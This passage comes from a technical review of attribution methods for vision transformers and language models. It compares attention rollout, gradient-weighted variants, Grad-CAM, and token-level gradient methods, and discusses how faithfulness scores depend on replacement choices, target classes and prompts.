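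The attention rollout formula contains no target class. The network computes all its attention weights before it applies the last layer's class weights, so "greyhound" and "tench" get the same map, and the difference between their maps is zero everywhere. Rollout also doesn't account for the information that tokens pass on, so a patch can get a high value even if its information affects no logit.

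Chefer, Gur and Wolf made the idea class-specific, also in 2020. They use relevance propagation to carry the target logit back to each attention weight and multiply the result by the gradient of that logit with respect to the same weight. They then set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\Big(\nabla A_h^{(l)} \odot \rho_h^{(l)}\Big)^{+}$$

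Here $\rho_h^{(l)}$ is the relevance of the attention weights in head $h$. Multiplying these tables across the layers gives the map, as in rollout.

A simpler version, gradient-weighted attention rollout, uses the attention weights themselves in place of $\rho$. Here is an example with one head and two patches:

| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gradient of "beagle" | 5 | −1 |
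| Weight times gradient, "beagle" | 2 | −0.6 |
| Gradient of "tabby" | −2 | 3 |
| Weight times gradient, "tabby" | −0.8 | 1.8 |

Plain rollout gives more weight to the cat patch for both classes, while the gradient version highlights the dog for "beagle" and the cat for "tabby". Setting negative products to zero hides that the cat patch lowers the "beagle" logit. Eriksson and colleagues therefore kept the signs in their contrastive version and started from the probability.

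The simpler method was tested on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on photographs of food. In a picture where the network's prediction was split between pad thai and rice, the map for pad thai marked the noodles and the map for rice marked the rice. Starting from the probability added detail to the maps for this picture, but changed little in a picture where one class dominated. Convolutional networks behave the same way. These are a few examples judged by eye, so they show that the method can separate classes but don't measure how often it does.

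### Grad-CAM on patches

Grad-CAM can be applied to a vision transformer by arranging the patch tokens in their original 14 by 14 grid and treating each position in their vectors as a channel. ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers per token, which gives 768 feature maps. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

In ViT-B/16, however, the cells of a Grad-CAM map no longer add up to the logit. In ResNet-50, global average pooling gives every cell of a final feature map the same gradient. In ViT-B/16, only the class token reaches the logits, so the patch tokens that leave the last block have a gradient of zero, and a Grad-CAM map computed there would be blank. The user has to choose an earlier layer, from which the patch tokens still pass through at least one attention block. The gradients there vary from patch to patch, so averaging them loses information.

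Grad-CAM also assumes that each token still describes its own patch. Each convolution moves information only a short distance, but attention can carry it across the whole image from the first layer. Eriksson and colleagues found that most of their transformer maps looked unrelated to the image, and the layer that produced the few good ones varied from photograph to photograph.

Schinagl and colleagues' measurements agree with this. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for the predicted class, so higher values are better. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches and has only 49 of them.

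| Method | What it uses | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Patch tokens and their average gradients | 0.212 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path | 0.369 | 0.365 |
| LeGrad | Gradients of the attention weights | 0.400 | 0.358 |
| Transition attention | Attention across layers, with integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.348 |
| TIS | Runs with subsets of the tokens | 0.496 | 0.439 |

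Grad-CAM came last of eight established methods on both transformers. On ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network, it tied with HiResCAM for first place among five methods, at 0.352. The other four were all related to Grad-CAM, so this result alone doesn't show a reversal in the ranking.

Møller and colleagues ran the same methods on both kinds of network. Grad-CAM++ did better than integrated gradients on ResNet-50 but worse on the vision transformer. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that Grad-CAM-type methods do worse, relative to other methods, on transformers. The scores are not comparable between networks, because the networks can react differently to blanked-out areas.

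### Keeping the same amount of text

Tests on text can go wrong before the choice of replacement even matters. The test that Huang and Chan corrected favours methods with high attributions, because they keep more of the text. The correction chooses the power $\alpha$ for each map so that the average attribution equals a set share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Attributions of 0.64 and 0.04 keep 34% of the tokens on average. Raising them to the power $\alpha = ½$ gives 0.8 and 0.2, which keep 50% on average without changing how the tokens rank. The score is based on how far the model's whole next-token distribution moves, averaged over many values of $\pi$.

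The correction nearly reversed the ranking on film reviews. Before the correction, the two lowest scores on Llama came from raw attention and value zeroing, which blanks out one token's contribution to attention and measures the effect. Attention kept only 17 words on average and value zeroing only 8, far fewer than random attributions, which ranked second. When the share of words kept was held constant, attention and value zeroing took the top two places on both Llama and Mistral, and random attributions came last.

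Deletion and insertion curves for images avoid this problem because every map removes the same number of pixels at each step, but the average-drop score, which multiplies the photograph by the map, does not. On ViT-B/16, Schinagl and colleagues measured an average drop (lower is better) of 48.7% for MDA, a method that searches for the best order of patches, and 12.5% for another method, ViT-CX, even though MDA had the better deletion and insertion scores. A map that leaves more of the picture visible tends to score better on the average-drop test, just as an explanation with a high average attribution does on the uncorrected text test.

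### Replacing the tokens

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the verdict on a token map depends on what replaces the hidden tokens. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

They then compared the result with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the map beats, so guessing gives about 50%.

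In one example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the map selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full text scores 0.78 for a positive review, and the empty text scores 0.50. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, which keeps 79% of the signal, and the win rate is 92%. Replacing them with words from other reviews gives a score of 0.61, which keeps only 39% of the signal, and the win rate is 68%.

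They repeated this with seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. For attention maps, changing the replacement moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with filled gaps, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%, so the choice of replacement determined which method looked better. For Qwen on the same task, attention's win rate was about 77% with either replacement.

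Deletion gave higher win rates in some tests, but on long film reviews filling the gaps did so for most models, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little normal text. Replacing words with a marker for unknown text was the worst option. In a small test on GPT-2, it cut attention's win rate from 59.8% to 12.9%.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too strong for some of them. Half had win rates between 45% and 50%, so they may be no worse than random.

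Results for images also depend on the replacement. Black squares pushed ResNet-50 towards "crossword puzzle" and hid the differences between maps of breast scans. For both images and tokens, the remedy is to use more than one replacement and include a random ranking. Agreement between replacements is better evidence than a high score with one of them.

### Marked words and object outlines

Human annotations don't settle which maps are faithful. In the e-SNLI dataset, people marked the words that justify each answer. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between a map's overlap with those words and its win rate, with coefficients below 0.04 for all three models. About 400 examples per model were enough to detect a strong correlation, but they could have missed one weaker than about 0.14.

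Vision transformers show a similar split. On ViT-B/32, Schinagl and colleagues report that MDA matched object outlines better than TIS (average precision of 0.796 against 0.705), but TIS scored better on insertion and deletion (0.439 against 0.397). A map that follows the object more closely can therefore be worse at identifying the patches that change the score.

The faithfulness measures also rank methods differently. For ViT-B/16, on one set of 5,000 photographs, MDA did better than TIS on MAS (0.497 to 0.230), a score that takes the size of the attributions into account, but worse on the ROAD test (0.498 to 0.543).

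### Which gradient method is best for text?

Two recent papers report different rankings of token attribution methods, although both set token embeddings to zero in their main tests. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, integrated gradients beat input times gradient on all three tasks, and the plain gradient did about as well as a random order. Liu and colleagues tested six models on two tasks. Integrated gradients did worse than input times gradient in 7 of the 12 cases, tied in 2 and did better in 3. The plain gradient norm, which they call Semantic Scope, did far better than random in every case.

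Part of the conflict may come from the formulas. Liu and colleagues compute input times gradient as the Euclidean length of the vector of products, which discards the signs, while the more common version adds the products up. For a token with the embedding (2, −1, 0) and the gradient (0.5, 1, −3), the products are 1, −1 and 0. Their sum is 0 but their length is 1.41, so the same token can rank last under one version and fairly high under the other. The papers also use different models and tasks. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* tests what happens when only the top tokens remain, whereas Liu and colleagues remove at most 20% of the tokens.

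The choice of replacement matters here too. Liu and colleagues repeated their test using padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, instead of zeros. The table shows how far the log-probability of the correct token fell for Gemma-3 4B on German-to-English translation. A larger fall is better.

| Method | Zeros | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.34 | 0.42 |
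| Input times gradient | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Temperature Scope | 0.99 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients went from first place to a tie for last among the real methods, and Temperature Scope went from last to first. On the smaller Gemma model, padding almost eliminated the differences between methods. The Llama and Qwen results were more stable. It is too early to rank gradient methods for text in general.

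In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, rollout scored 2.46 on factual sentences, worse than the 8.56 of a random order. It also did much worse than a simple average of the attention weights on the other two tasks, so combining attention across layers does not guarantee a better explanation than reading it directly.

### Where text behaves differently

The choice of target affects token maps as it does image maps. For example, the tokens that explain why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying" differ from those that explain why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking". But methods that use the target don't always do better in tests on text. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, which ignore the target, matched or beat methods that use it in most of the settings Liu and colleagues tested, even though the test recorded the probability of one particular token. For the breast scans, by contrast,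 averaging Grad-CAM over the classes made it much worse.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that change the whole distribution are also the ones its most likely tokens depend on. That is plausible when the correct token is already likely. It would fail for a photograph of a cat and a dog, because the evidence for each class is in a different part of the image, and it may fail for a text with two competing answers.

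Changing the training loss also only partly carries over to language models. Gairola and colleagues report that training the last layer with the yes-or-no loss improves maps for both vision transformers and convolutional networks. Language models normally train with softmax, so their users have to contrast tokens to deal with shifts in the logits.

An ordinary image classifier receives only the picture, so it has no prompt whose wording could affect the results. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 the e-SNLI task in several wordings. The gradient's win rate was 14.7% with the standard prompt and 68.6% with one that asked for true, false or unknown, while attention's stayed close to 65%. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time with either prompt, no better than guessing among three answers, so a more capable model might be less sensitive to the wording. Still, a faithfulness score for a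 language model depends on the prompt as well as the model.
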